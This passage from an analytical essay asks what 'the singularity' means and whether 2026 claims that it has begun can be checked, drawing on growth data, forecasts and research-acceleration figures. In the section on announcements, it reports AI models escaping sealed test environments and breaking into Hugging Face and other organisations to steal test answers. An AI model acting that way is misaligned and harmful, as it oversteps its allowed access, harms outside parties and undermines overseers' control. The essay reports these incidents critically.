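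This objection is strong if the singularity is supposed to be like the Rapture, which nobody would need to be told about. It is weaker for other meanings of the word. People might argue throughout a soft takeoff about whether it was happening, even if the changes were enormous.

It also isn't clear that anyone missed the industrial revolution. Shalizi calls modern institutions "the coldest of all cold monsters", a phrase Nietzsche used about the state in the 1880s. Bisson writes that all that was solid has melted into air, adapting a line from the *Communist Manifesto* of 1848. Both writers describe their supposedly unnoticed singularity in the words of people who noticed it at the time. Those people didn't have the word "singularity", but a change in history can be real without a particular name.

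### What else a singularity might need

A commenter on lethargic_man's review, fanf, gave a more direct answer to the problem of too many singularities. Many technologies have changed the world in ways that were nearly impossible to foresee, but for a singularity of Vinge's kind "Unpredictability is necessary but not sufficient". This is a sound reply. A candidate for US president has to be at least 35 years old, and the office isn't imaginary just because millions of people meet this condition, since there are other conditions too.

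fanf's other condition was a sustained and increasing rate of change that people couldn't keep up with unless they had augmented themselves. Another reader asked what counted as augmentation: "Is a stick and a clay tablet augmentation?" A person with a clay tablet can remember far more than a person without one, so it arguably is. fanf admitted that this was a good point and asked instead whether technology could improve at an infinite rate. In three short comments they had got from Pierre's definition to Boris's.

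Vinge's condition is simpler. A reader replied to the New Atlantis post by quoting Vinge's view that superhumanity is the essence of the singularity. This rules out farming and steam engines, however unpredictable their effects were, and also the ARPANET. An event that meets this condition would also be unlike anything in recorded history, as people who speak of *the* singularity usually want it to be.

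But Vinge's condition clearly excludes past events only if "superhuman" is clearly defined. The reader with the clay tablet could ask whether a scribe was superhuman compared with someone who couldn't write. Most people would say no, because the scribe had the same kind of brain as everyone else. Yet Vinge accepted that a person working closely enough with a computer might count. Shalizi's markets are also hard to classify. A market sets millions of prices that no individual could calculate, but it can't write a letter or play chess. Markets don't qualify if a superintelligence has to exceed people at nearly all intellectual tasks, but if one important task is enough, superhuman systems have existed for centuries.

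### Several singularities

We could also drop the idea that the singularity happens only once. Wood insists on an unprecedented discontinuity, but Ulam wrote only of an end to human affairs as we know them. Farming ended human affairs as hunters knew them, and factories ended them as farmers knew them. Even Vinge had one precedent in mind, the rise of humankind among the animals.

Hanson, who had pressed Vinge on the word "unknowable" in 1998, later accepted past singularities and proposed a way to find them. In a 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, he looked for sudden, very large increases in the rate of economic growth. He measured growth by the time the human economy takes to double in size:

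| Way of life | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | A quarter of a million years |
| Farming | 900 years |
| Industry | 15 years |

The start of farming multiplied the economy's growth rate by more than two hundred, and the start of industry then multiplied it by about sixty. A third change of similar size would make the economy double every few weeks or months.

Hanson's test is much better than Pierre's because most candidates fail it. Farming and industry pass, but writing fails because it appeared in the middle of the farming era and brought no comparable jump in growth. The ARPANET also fails, since the world economy has, if anything, grown more slowly since 1969 than in the decade before. Anyone who disagrees with these results can argue about the growth figures instead of what "singularity" ought to mean.

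There are no national accounts from 8000 BCE, though, so estimates of early growth depend heavily on guesses about population. Two past cases are also too few to show that a third is coming. Hanson's test could miss a change that Vinge would consider the most important in history. For example, if someone built a superhuman mind that worked only on mathematics, the economy might keep growing at its usual rate.

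His test dates singularities very roughly, which is appropriate because "sudden" here means sudden compared with the growth that came before. Farming took thousands of years to spread, but that is a small fraction of the 250,000 years the hunters' economy took to double. Industry took over within a couple of centuries, much less than the 900 years the farming economy took to double.

### Vague boundaries and missing criteria

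The industrial revolution shows that an event can be real without an exact date. Many historians say it began in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century, though Yakovenko's population figures point to about 1700. Nobody can name the hour it started, but nobody doubts that it happened. So being unable to say exactly when the singularity happens is not enough reason to reject the idea.

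That defence works for a vague boundary, but people who disagree about the date of the singularity often have a different problem. The ARPANET is a useful comparison because its history is well documented.

The ARPANET became a working network sometime between September 1969, when its builders installed the first IMP, and 1971, by which time people were using it regularly. The boundary is vague, but it still makes sense to ask when the network started working. More documents might narrow the range a little, and the remaining uncertainty is no reason to conclude that the network never worked.

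Barker dates the ARPANET's first message to early October because he counts a message between IMPs. Kleinrock dates it to 29 October because he counts a message between hosts. They don't disagree about what happened on either day. Both of these competing criteria are clear, and no document could show that one is correct, but the difficulty disappears once each man says which kind of message he means.

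Finally, suppose someone asks when the ARPANET made the future unpredictable. Reading every log that BBN and UCLA kept wouldn't help us answer, because nobody has said what would distinguish the right day from the wrong one. Pierre's singularity is an ill-defined date of this kind. He gives it to the hour, but he has no criterion for choosing it over other dates, and the precision makes this harder to notice.

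A vague boundary does no real harm to the concept of a singularity. It means that we should date the event to a decade or a century, as Hanson does, rather than to a day. Competing criteria do more harm, at least to the word. Shalizi places the singularity in the long nineteenth century, Kurzweil places it in 2045, and Vinge expected it between 2005 and 2030, but they are dating different things. Each writer's concept can still be sound, but it is a mistake to switch between them, for example by citing the speed of industrial change as evidence that superhuman minds are on the way.

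A concept fails if it has no criterion, because no evidence can then favour one date over another. The argument from farming and writing shows that the singularity has no criterion if it is defined only by unpredictability. It doesn't show that Vinge, Hanson or Boris lacks one. Boris's criterion, infinitely fast change, is clear even if nothing ever meets it.

A boundary can also be so vague that it is hardly better than none. If "superhuman" might apply to anything from a scribe with a clay tablet to a machine that outthinks all of humanity, Vinge's singularity could have happened at any time in the last five thousand years, or it may not have happened yet. Anyone who uses his definition therefore has to say how far beyond an ordinary person a mind must be, and at which tasks.

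## Claims that the singularity has already begun

Several leaders of AI companies now say that we are in the middle of the singularity, whereas the people in Stross's bar all place it either behind them or ahead of them. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He added that humanity was close to building superintelligence, and that so far this was much less weird than it should be.

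If the singularity has already begun, it is a period, like the industrial revolution, rather than a moment. Vinge allowed for this with his soft takeoff. Altman went further and described the singularity as undramatic, with each wonder becoming routine. In his example, people are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, and soon they ask when it will write a beautiful novel. He expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, but he also expected people to still love their families and swim in lakes.

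Altman's essay combines all three of Yudkowsky's schools. "Event horizon" is the name of one. "Takeoff" comes from the intelligence explosion school, since people in AI use it for the moment when AI begins to improve itself, as Fortune (2025) explained that month. Altman admitted that no AI system was rewriting its own code unaided, and called what he saw "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He then described progress as one smooth exponential curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This description matches the accelerating change school, but it fits badly with his opening line, because an exponential curve has no special point to pass.

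Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, pointed out that people also loved their families and swam in lakes in 1000 BCE, so Altman's prediction that they would still do so in the 2030s meant little more than that they would be alive. He also objected that the world becomes strange once a superintelligence exists, not when people are close to building one. If so, a calm 2025 is no evidence that the rest of the period will be calm.

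Altman expected people to adapt, as they did after the industrial revolution, and to merge slowly with machines. Mowshowitz doubted both. He argued that displaced workers used to find new jobs, but a superintelligence would do the new jobs better too. He also pointed to chess, where teams of people and computers could beat computers alone for a while, until the people no longer added anything.

### Who says we are in it, and what they mean

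In January 2025, Sam Altman posted that we were near the singularity but that it was unclear on which side, according to the Israeli news item *נקודת האל-חזור* (Kikar HaShabbat, 2026). He was more certain on a podcast released on 25 July 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We're now, like, in the singularity." His only explanation was that this was the moment he and his colleagues used to talk about over lunch, not very seriously.

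Journalists then explained what he meant to their readers in different ways. ABC News described the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, described it as AI that surpasses humans. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* described a threshold beyond which humans cannot predict the technology's advance. By November, the summary of Kahn (2026), *Welcome to the singularity*, described AI as driving change faster than humans can keep up. Each of these claims could be true or false regardless of the others.

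Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival AI business, has announced the singularity in response to three kinds of evidence. In January 2026, for example, David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, wrote that AI coding tools had let him finish more projects in one holiday than in the previous decade. Musk replied that 2026 was the year of the singularity. Holz's productivity is at most evidence of accelerating change.

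On 22 July he wrote "We are in the Singularity" in response to a post about recent AI advances, including an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack software, with their safeguards deliberately reduced. The models escaped from the sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

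Musk's third announcement came on 22 November. Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity," Musk wrote, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). This time he tied the singularity to the existence of superintelligence, a condition close to Vinge's. He didn't say which model met that condition, or explain his claim four months earlier that we were already in the singularity.

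Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was more cautious. On 20 May he said that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". According to Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, Hassabis regarded the recent progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal for the singularity. Live Science nevertheless counted him among those who think we are in its early stages. The metaphor allows both readings, because foothills can be seen as part of the mountains or as the approach to them. Either way, Hassabis expects something much larger ahead, so his claim depends more on a future event than Altman's does.

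Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said in March that AGI had effectively arrived. He later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. These statements are compatible, since a machine could match people at most intellectual work without causing a singularity.

### The replies

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, complained that none of the speakers had defined the term and that, as far as he knew, nobody had asked them to. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he tried several definitions himself. He argued that people have not merged with machines, that we can still see some way into the future, and that an age of abundance hasn't arrived, because employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI have quietly rehired people. He thought it "laughable"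 to suggest that anyone had built Good's ultraintelligent machine. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had listed ten tasks for an AI system as good as the best humans, such as writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. By his count, current systems could do two at most.

Marcus wrote this in July, before the largest mathematical results of 2026, so his count may already be out of date. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis shouldn't count for less because mathematics has no Nobel Prize. His complaint about definitions has held up better. He also preferred Hassabis's word "foothills", which he called safer.

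Business Insider put Altman's remark to several researchers, and Shivam summarises their answers. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said he did not believe that the threshold had been met and did not think Altman believed it either. He noted that a month earlier Altman had spoken of AI doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. This is a good argument if Altman meant an intelligence explosion. If he meant a gradual period in which AI's share of research rises, he could expect most of the rise to come later. But Altman himself had used the word "takeoff" in 2025, and his later schedule implied that the takeoff had barely begun.

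Roman Yampolskiy, who had argued that superintelligence must be unpredictable, said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." That is true in Good's and Vinge's senses of the word. Under the core claim of accelerating change, however, the word mostly means rapid progress. Yampolskiy and Altman could therefore agree about how fast AI is improving and still disagree about whether the singularity has begun.

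James Barrat, an author who has long warned about advanced AI, was the only one of the group to agree with Altman. He cited the Hugging Face break-in as proof that AI had "slipped from our control". Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 actions in the attack over several days, and found that the models had changed tactics whenever something blocked them. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude had also escaped from a test environment and hacked outside organisations.

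Brian Jackson, a research director at the Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in a singularity the AI would have to set its own goals and sustain itself, as well as escape. The models did neither, since they were pursuing a task that people had given them and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Jon Crowcroft, who works on computer networks at Cambridge, blamed incompetent security. Both explanations can be right, and neither is very reassuring, but the incident is poor evidence for a singularity of Good's or Vinge's kind, because computer worms have been escaping from their makers for decades without being intelligent.

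The economist Ajay Agrawal objected more generally that AI systems "do not want anything" and get their purposes from people. Jackson's condition about goals is similar. But an intelligence explosion doesn't require machines to want it. Good's loop could run if people told an AI system to design a better one, and told the better one to do the same.

### The evidence of late 2026

Whether the singularity has begun depends on the meaning, and also on whether one takes the core claim of each school or the strong one. The verdicts for early December 2026 come out roughly like this:

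| Meaning | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Met within AI, unclear elsewhere | Partly met: the trends are steep, but their slopes change |
| Event horizon | Partly met: AI surpasses people in some fields | Unmet: people still make successful forecasts |
| Intelligence explosion | Partly met: AI speeds up AI research | Unmet: people still direct the work, and nothing has run away |

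The best evidence for acceleration comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. It rates each task by the time a skilled person needs, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts this length at about four minutes for the company's best model of March 2024, an hour and a half for a model released a year later, and twelve hours for one released a year after that. METR found that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, could manage at least sixteen hours, close to the limit of existing tests. Today's best agents often finish software tasks that would take a person a day or more.

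According to Anthropic, the doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four. That is faster than a steady exponential, so extending the old trend would have given predictions that were too low. The three models Anthropic mentions don't clearly show this change, since the increase was about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. On those figures alone, growth was slowing, but three models are too few to settle it, and both rates are very fast.

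The companies are also releasing models more often. Anthropic took 444 days to get from one leading model to the next, then 186, then 73, and in 2026 the average was about 60. But a company can speed up its releases by giving smaller improvements a new version number.

Change in AI is accelerating, but it is harder to say that about life in general, since Marcus's rehired employees still go to work. The evidence best supports this meaning of the singularity, but Altman has the least reason to use the word "now" for it, because technology was also helping people make better technology in 1975.

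#### Mathematics and greater minds

The case for the event horizon depends on whether minds greater than ours exist. In July a mathematician used one of Anthropic's models to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for decades. In September OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?*, written about two weeks later, concluded that people would soon no longer be the most capable actors in the world.

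The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. In *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, Bauschard (2026) grouped it with other results from the same week. Anthropic and OpenAI published rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture about the difficulty of computation within five hours of each other. A historian used an OpenAI model to identify, in 22 minutes, the probable artist of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808. Bauschard asked whether the singularity might begin with a period like those six days.

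AI systems have now solved mathematical problems that the best human mathematicians had tried and failed to solve for generations. People were involved in some of this work, and Alpöge shares the credit with Claude for the Riemann hypothesis, but people had been working on that problem without Claude since the nineteenth century.

A superintelligence has to surpass people at nearly all intellectual tasks, not just mathematics. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, replied to Musk in November that we still don't have cars that can drive themselves in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about twenty hours of practice. Driving is an odd test of intellect, since a disembodied mind could be superintelligent without being able to drive. A better example is ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to test whether a system can learn unfamiliar skills. In July the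 best model scored 30.2%, while people generally score close to 100%. That figure is several months old, and such scores have been rising quickly. But a system can be far above people in one field and below them in another, so Musk's "unequivocal" is wrong, though his excitement is understandable.

The strong claim, that nobody can see past the horizon, conflicts with one of Altman's own predictions. In the June 2025 essay in which he declared us past it, he also predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems that could "figure out novel insights", and it did. If nobody can see past the horizon, he should have been able to predict this only by luck. His other near-term forecast, that robots may be doing tasks in the real world in 2027, is still to be tested.

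#### Machines that help to build machines

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence about AI's part in AI research, with figures up to May 2026. By then Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain, since more code isn't necessarily more progress. In March, 130 of its research staff estimated their output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median estimate was about four times as much, which the company also thought was somewhat high.

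Writing code is only part of research, so Anthropic tested other parts. In one test, a model gets a program that trains a small AI system and has to make it run faster. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. In another test, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. However, their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

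People had chosen that problem and written the scoring rules, and the models are weakest at making such choices. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, rated the model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it did so only about 20% of the time. Claude can often improve on a researcher's mistakes, but an intelligence explosion would require more than that.

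The work that people still do limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose that AI does 80% of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. The research then takes a fifth of the time it used to, and improving the AI at its part can't make it any faster. If AI does 95%, the limit is a twentyfold speed-up. This is known in computer engineering as Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it, because its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. A twentyfold speed-up would be extraordinary, but growth can't run away unless people stop taking part or the amount of work they do in each round keeps shrinking.

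Anthropic said of recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet", and added that getting there is not inevitable. Crowcroft was less impressed by the trend. He accepted that AI was slowly coming to do most of the work of improving AI, but said that using tools to make better tools dates back to flint tools. That comparison fits an engineer using a good compiler, a program that translates code for a machine to run, better than it fits a tool that proposes its own hypotheses and designs every experiment. Even people who accept self-improvement as the test can disagree about whether it has been met, as two South African experts did when speaking to van Rooyen for *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026).

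By some other definitions, the singularity clearly hasn't begun. People haven't merged with machines, as Kurzweil's definition requires. The world economy isn't doubling every few months, as it would in Hanson's next singularity. Nothing is changing at an infinite rate, so Boris can still say "not yet".

### Can anyone tell from inside?

Nick Bostrom told Business Insider that we might enter the singularity without knowing it, which might support Altman's claim. He compared this to falling into a large black hole, where a person crosses the event horizon without noticing anything, though she can never return. Bostrom didn't say that we had entered the singularity. He saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because today's AI systems don't keep learning as they work. He compared using one to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the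 job".

The comparison answers one objection to Altman, that life still feels normal. If crossing the event horizon would feel like nothing, then feeling nothing doesn't show whether we have crossed it. People in 1925 and 1975 felt no crossing either, and Altman doesn't claim that they had passed the event horizon.

The physics helps him even less than this suggests. A traveller who knew a black hole's mass and her own path could calculate when she would cross the horizon, even if she couldn't feel it, but nobody has a comparable theory of technology. Also, an event horizon is strictly the boundary of the region from which nothing will ever escape, so its present location depends on what happens later. If enough matter is going to fall in, a traveller may already be inside a horizon while the space around her is still quite ordinary, and no measurement she makes there could reveal it.

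The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that an exponential curve looks the same from every point on it, so the feeling of being at a critical point is no evidence of being at one, or that the singularity has begun. Altman had used nearly the same idea a year earlier to reassure his readers that the singularity would be manageable.

Seth is right about the feeling, but his conclusion that we will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight doesn't follow. Hindsight is no better on a true exponential, because the past looks flat from every later point. Someone in 2060 would see 2026 as an uneventful year. Hindsight helps only if the curve changes shape or if somebody has said in advance what to look for.

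Under either argument, people can still check the facts behind an announcement, such as whether a model proved a theorem or who chose the problems it worked on, even during the most rapid change. Shivam similarly says that a system is either doing recursive self-improvement or it isn't, though Altman's "larval" version suggests that there will be cases in between. It is harder to know whether these facts belong to a period called the singularity, just as a Bohemian villager in 1618 could know that there was a war on but not that it was the Thirty Years' War.

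Altman's 2025 phrase goes further, because being past an event horizon means there is no way back. Marcus flatly denies this, saying that we could shut the systems off and that we don't mainly because of greed. In July more than 1,100 researchers at the leading AI companies asked governments to prepare ways to slow development. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, said the obstacle was a failure of coordination, in which no company will stop alone. Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if its main competitors did too and everyone could verify it. Whether we are past the point of no return therefore depends partly on a decision that people haven't made. If they stopped development next year and never resumed it, Altman's claim of June 2025 would have been wrong.

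## Definitions that can be checked

An operational definition of the singularity would name an observation or measurement that settles whether it has begun. It needs a threshold and someone with enough access to judge whether anything has crossed it. Crossing the threshold should also have some connection with the transformation of human life that made the idea interesting, or people would have no reason to care about the result.

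Economists date recessions fairly well, though recessions also have no clear start or end. In the United States, a committee looks at figures such as employment and income and decides when each recession started. On 1 December 2008 it announced that one had begun in December 2007, which was too late to serve as a warning but gave everyone a date to use.

A definition can yield a number and still not be checkable. In *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019) proposed a formal metric for the event, by which they meant AGI, and got a probability of 83%. They used seven achievements, such as Deep Blue's chess victory, to update a probability for each of nine abilities, such as creativity and reasoning, and then averaged the results. But the probabilities they put in were their own judgments, and an ability with no evidence scored 50%, so the metric would have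 given 50% even if there had been no achievements at all. They also said that no date followed from the result, so no event in any particular year could show it to be wrong.

### Chalmers's ladder

Chalmers's 2010 article divides the event into three stages. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an ordinary person, and "AI+" is one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" exceeds the most intelligent person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. His argument runs:

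1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban.

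Dividing the argument into premises is useful because someone can accept the first, reject the third, and say exactly where they disagree. People can roughly check whether a machine has reached the lower levels by comparing it with human beings on a long list of tasks, but they can't check the top level this way because no test measures mice and mathematicians on the same scale. The time limits are also so long that nobody now alive is likely to see the argument fail. Even a government ban on advanced AI from next year until 2300 wouldn't refute it.

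### Nordhaus's economic tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked in ordinary statistics for signs that improvements in computing were about to make economic growth accelerate sharply. He therefore didn't have to measure intelligence.

The answer depends on how easily computing can replace other things. If its price falls by 10% and people buy much more of it, its share of spending rises, and the fastest-improving part of the economy gradually becomes most of the economy. If they buy only slightly more, its share shrinks, and growth depends increasingly on things that improve slowly, such as haircuts and nursing. Similarly, if firms can easily replace workers with computers and software, capital eventually does nearly all the production, and growth no longer depends on adding people.

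Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. He found little sign that consumers were shifting their spending in the way it would require, and productivity growth wasn't accelerating. Capital's share of income had been rising, as the theory predicts, but so slowly that any singularity would be many decades away.

Anyone can judge the results of these tests by looking up the figures. The tests are also relevant to human life, because a large enough change in growth would alter how nearly everyone lives. Their thresholds are less clear, since most of them measure the direction of a trend, and capital's share of income can rise for reasons unrelated to computers, such as weaker trade unions. They are also slow and, like Hanson's test, would miss a superhuman mathematician until firms found a use for its theorems. Nordhaus's data predate today's AI agents, so his negative result is good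 evidence about the 2010s but much weaker evidence about 2026.

### Sixty-nine years between two wordings

In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, gives the survey's two medians that people usually quote: 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable.

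An occupation is a collection of tasks, and both questions asked what would be feasible, not what employers would do. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply can do every job, so the second milestone shouldn't come later than the first, let alone 69 years later. Perhaps the word "occupation" made people think of patients who want a human nurse. Anyone who quoted only one of these medians as the experts' date for AGI was giving a date that reflected the question's wording as much as the experts' forecasts. The answers also depended on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or for the year that matched a given probability. The same contradiction appeared the year before, when the medians were 2060 and 2164, and both dates moved a long way in one year.

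Even when a forecasting question has detailed rules, the predicted date can depend on how the question defines general AI. Metaculus has two questions about when general AI will arrive. The stricter one requires a system that can pass a long Turing test and assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. The weaker one requires no robotics, but the system must be able to play Montezuma's Revenge, an old Atari game. A delay in robotics could move the two dates years apart even if nobody changed their mind about machine intelligence.

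Companies' forecasts often need checkable definitions too. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction, then tried to restate it so that events could prove it true or false.

### Milestones in AI research

The AI Futures Project has largely replaced the term AGI with narrower milestones. Several of them depend on "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and of learning from the results. The test for each milestone is to imagine the system dropped into the present day.

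| Milestone | Test |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Using 5% of an AI company's computing power, it replaces all the human coders and gets as much done as they would without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | It passes the coding test and, using 1% of the computing power, shows as much research taste as a staff in which everyone equals the best researcher |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Its lead over the company's best researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one |
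| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it can fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
| Artificial superintelligence | It does those jobs with a lead over the best human twice as large as the best human's lead over the median professional |

These definitions are much better than "AGI", but some are still hard to check. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the first as the point where a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. No company has to make that choice, so outsiders will probably have to infer what a company would choose from smaller experiments.

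The third definition is exact but hard to check. The project measures a researcher's lead in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread for a bell curve. If the best researcher is one in a thousand, she is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and the machine has to be about 9.3 above it. On a bell curve, roughly one person in 10²⁰ is that good, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived. A judge would have no such person to compare the machine with, and would have to assume that talent follows a bell curve that far out.

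Even these forecasters vary a little in how they define their terms. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes TED-AI once as AI that can automate all white-collar work and once as AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. The test in the table requires neither, and a system could pass it and still fail at 5% of remote jobs.

### The forecasts of 2026

A good choice of measure can make the exact threshold less important. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used how much AI speeds up programmers to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses were that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed (the multiplier minus one) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to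 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. That gives May 2028.

Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, as the group's full model suggests, moves the date by less than four months. If programmers are now only 1.2 times as fast, which is the top of a range in a METR study that METR itself thought too low, the date moves by about a year. With this measure, uncertainty about the present speed-up therefore affects the date more than uncertainty about the definition. The threshold is a serious problem with METR's other measure, the length of task that AI can complete, because the three forecasters weren't sure that any finite length would correspond to an Automated Coder.

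A shared definition also rules out wording as the cause of a disagreement. After weighing everything, three forecasters gave different medians for the same milestone, the Automated Coder: Kokotajlo gave November 2027, Brendan Halstead gave January 2029 and Eli Lifland gave January 2030. Lifland put a 10% chance on its arriving after October 2070.

In November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical pace. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large from AI by November. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all of them expected it in 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of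 arriving before 2028. Their methods for forecasting the Superhuman AI Researcher's arrival gave medians from February 2027 to mid-2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz gave it a somewhat less than 50% chance of arriving in 2027.

All these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows down. The group left this unclear until August, when it admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some of the authors were assuming none. The condition matters because the same people are urging companies to pause. If the companies paused in March 2027, the forecast could not be judged right or wrong.

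### A judge with access

The METR report is also the best example so far of an outsider judging a threshold. METR spent about eleven weeks on data inside Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

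The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial. When people have a definition, they should disagree like this, knowing what they are measuring and roughly what the answer is. But "not yet by a factor of 2" and "about twice as fast" sound quite different in a headline. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

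Few other people can check the judge's verdict. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but it means the public knows the threshold, the judge and the verdict but can see little of the measurement behind them.

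### Thorstad's objection

Some critics think that a clear definition makes the singularity less believable. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad divides the hypothesis into three claims: the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow, this growth will accelerate for a sustained period, and it will continue until machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people control humanity's future. He is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he disputes the claimed growth.

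He begins with the burden of proof. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year and twenty years if intelligence doubles every two. A philosopher who expects one much sooner is making an extraordinary claim, and needs correspondingly good evidence. Thorstad then gives four reasons to expect slower growth:

- **Good ideas become harder to find.** In the 1950s a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the US. By the 2000s it produced less than one.
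- **A single bottleneck can delay everything.** Even if programs improve overnight, people still have to mine materials and build factories.
- **Physical limits get in the way.** Transistors are already so small that heat and quantum effects cause trouble.
- **Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in performance.

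Thorstad also attacks Chalmers's third premise, which relies on a "proportionality thesis" that more intelligent designers always make proportionately more intelligent systems. At 10% per generation, a thousandfold improvement takes 73 generations. Like Good's fourth step, the argument fails if the gains shrink too quickly. As evidence for the thesis, Chalmers compares Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who doesn't design computers. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

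This is a strong reply to Chalmers, whose thesis has to hold over many generations, but it is less decisive against the hypothesis itself. Falling research productivity rules out an explosion only if it falls faster than research effort grows. In Thorstad's own example, research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, but Moore's law continued because companies kept adding money and people. He thinks they can't do this forever. People hope, or fear, that AI systems would serve as the extra researchers.

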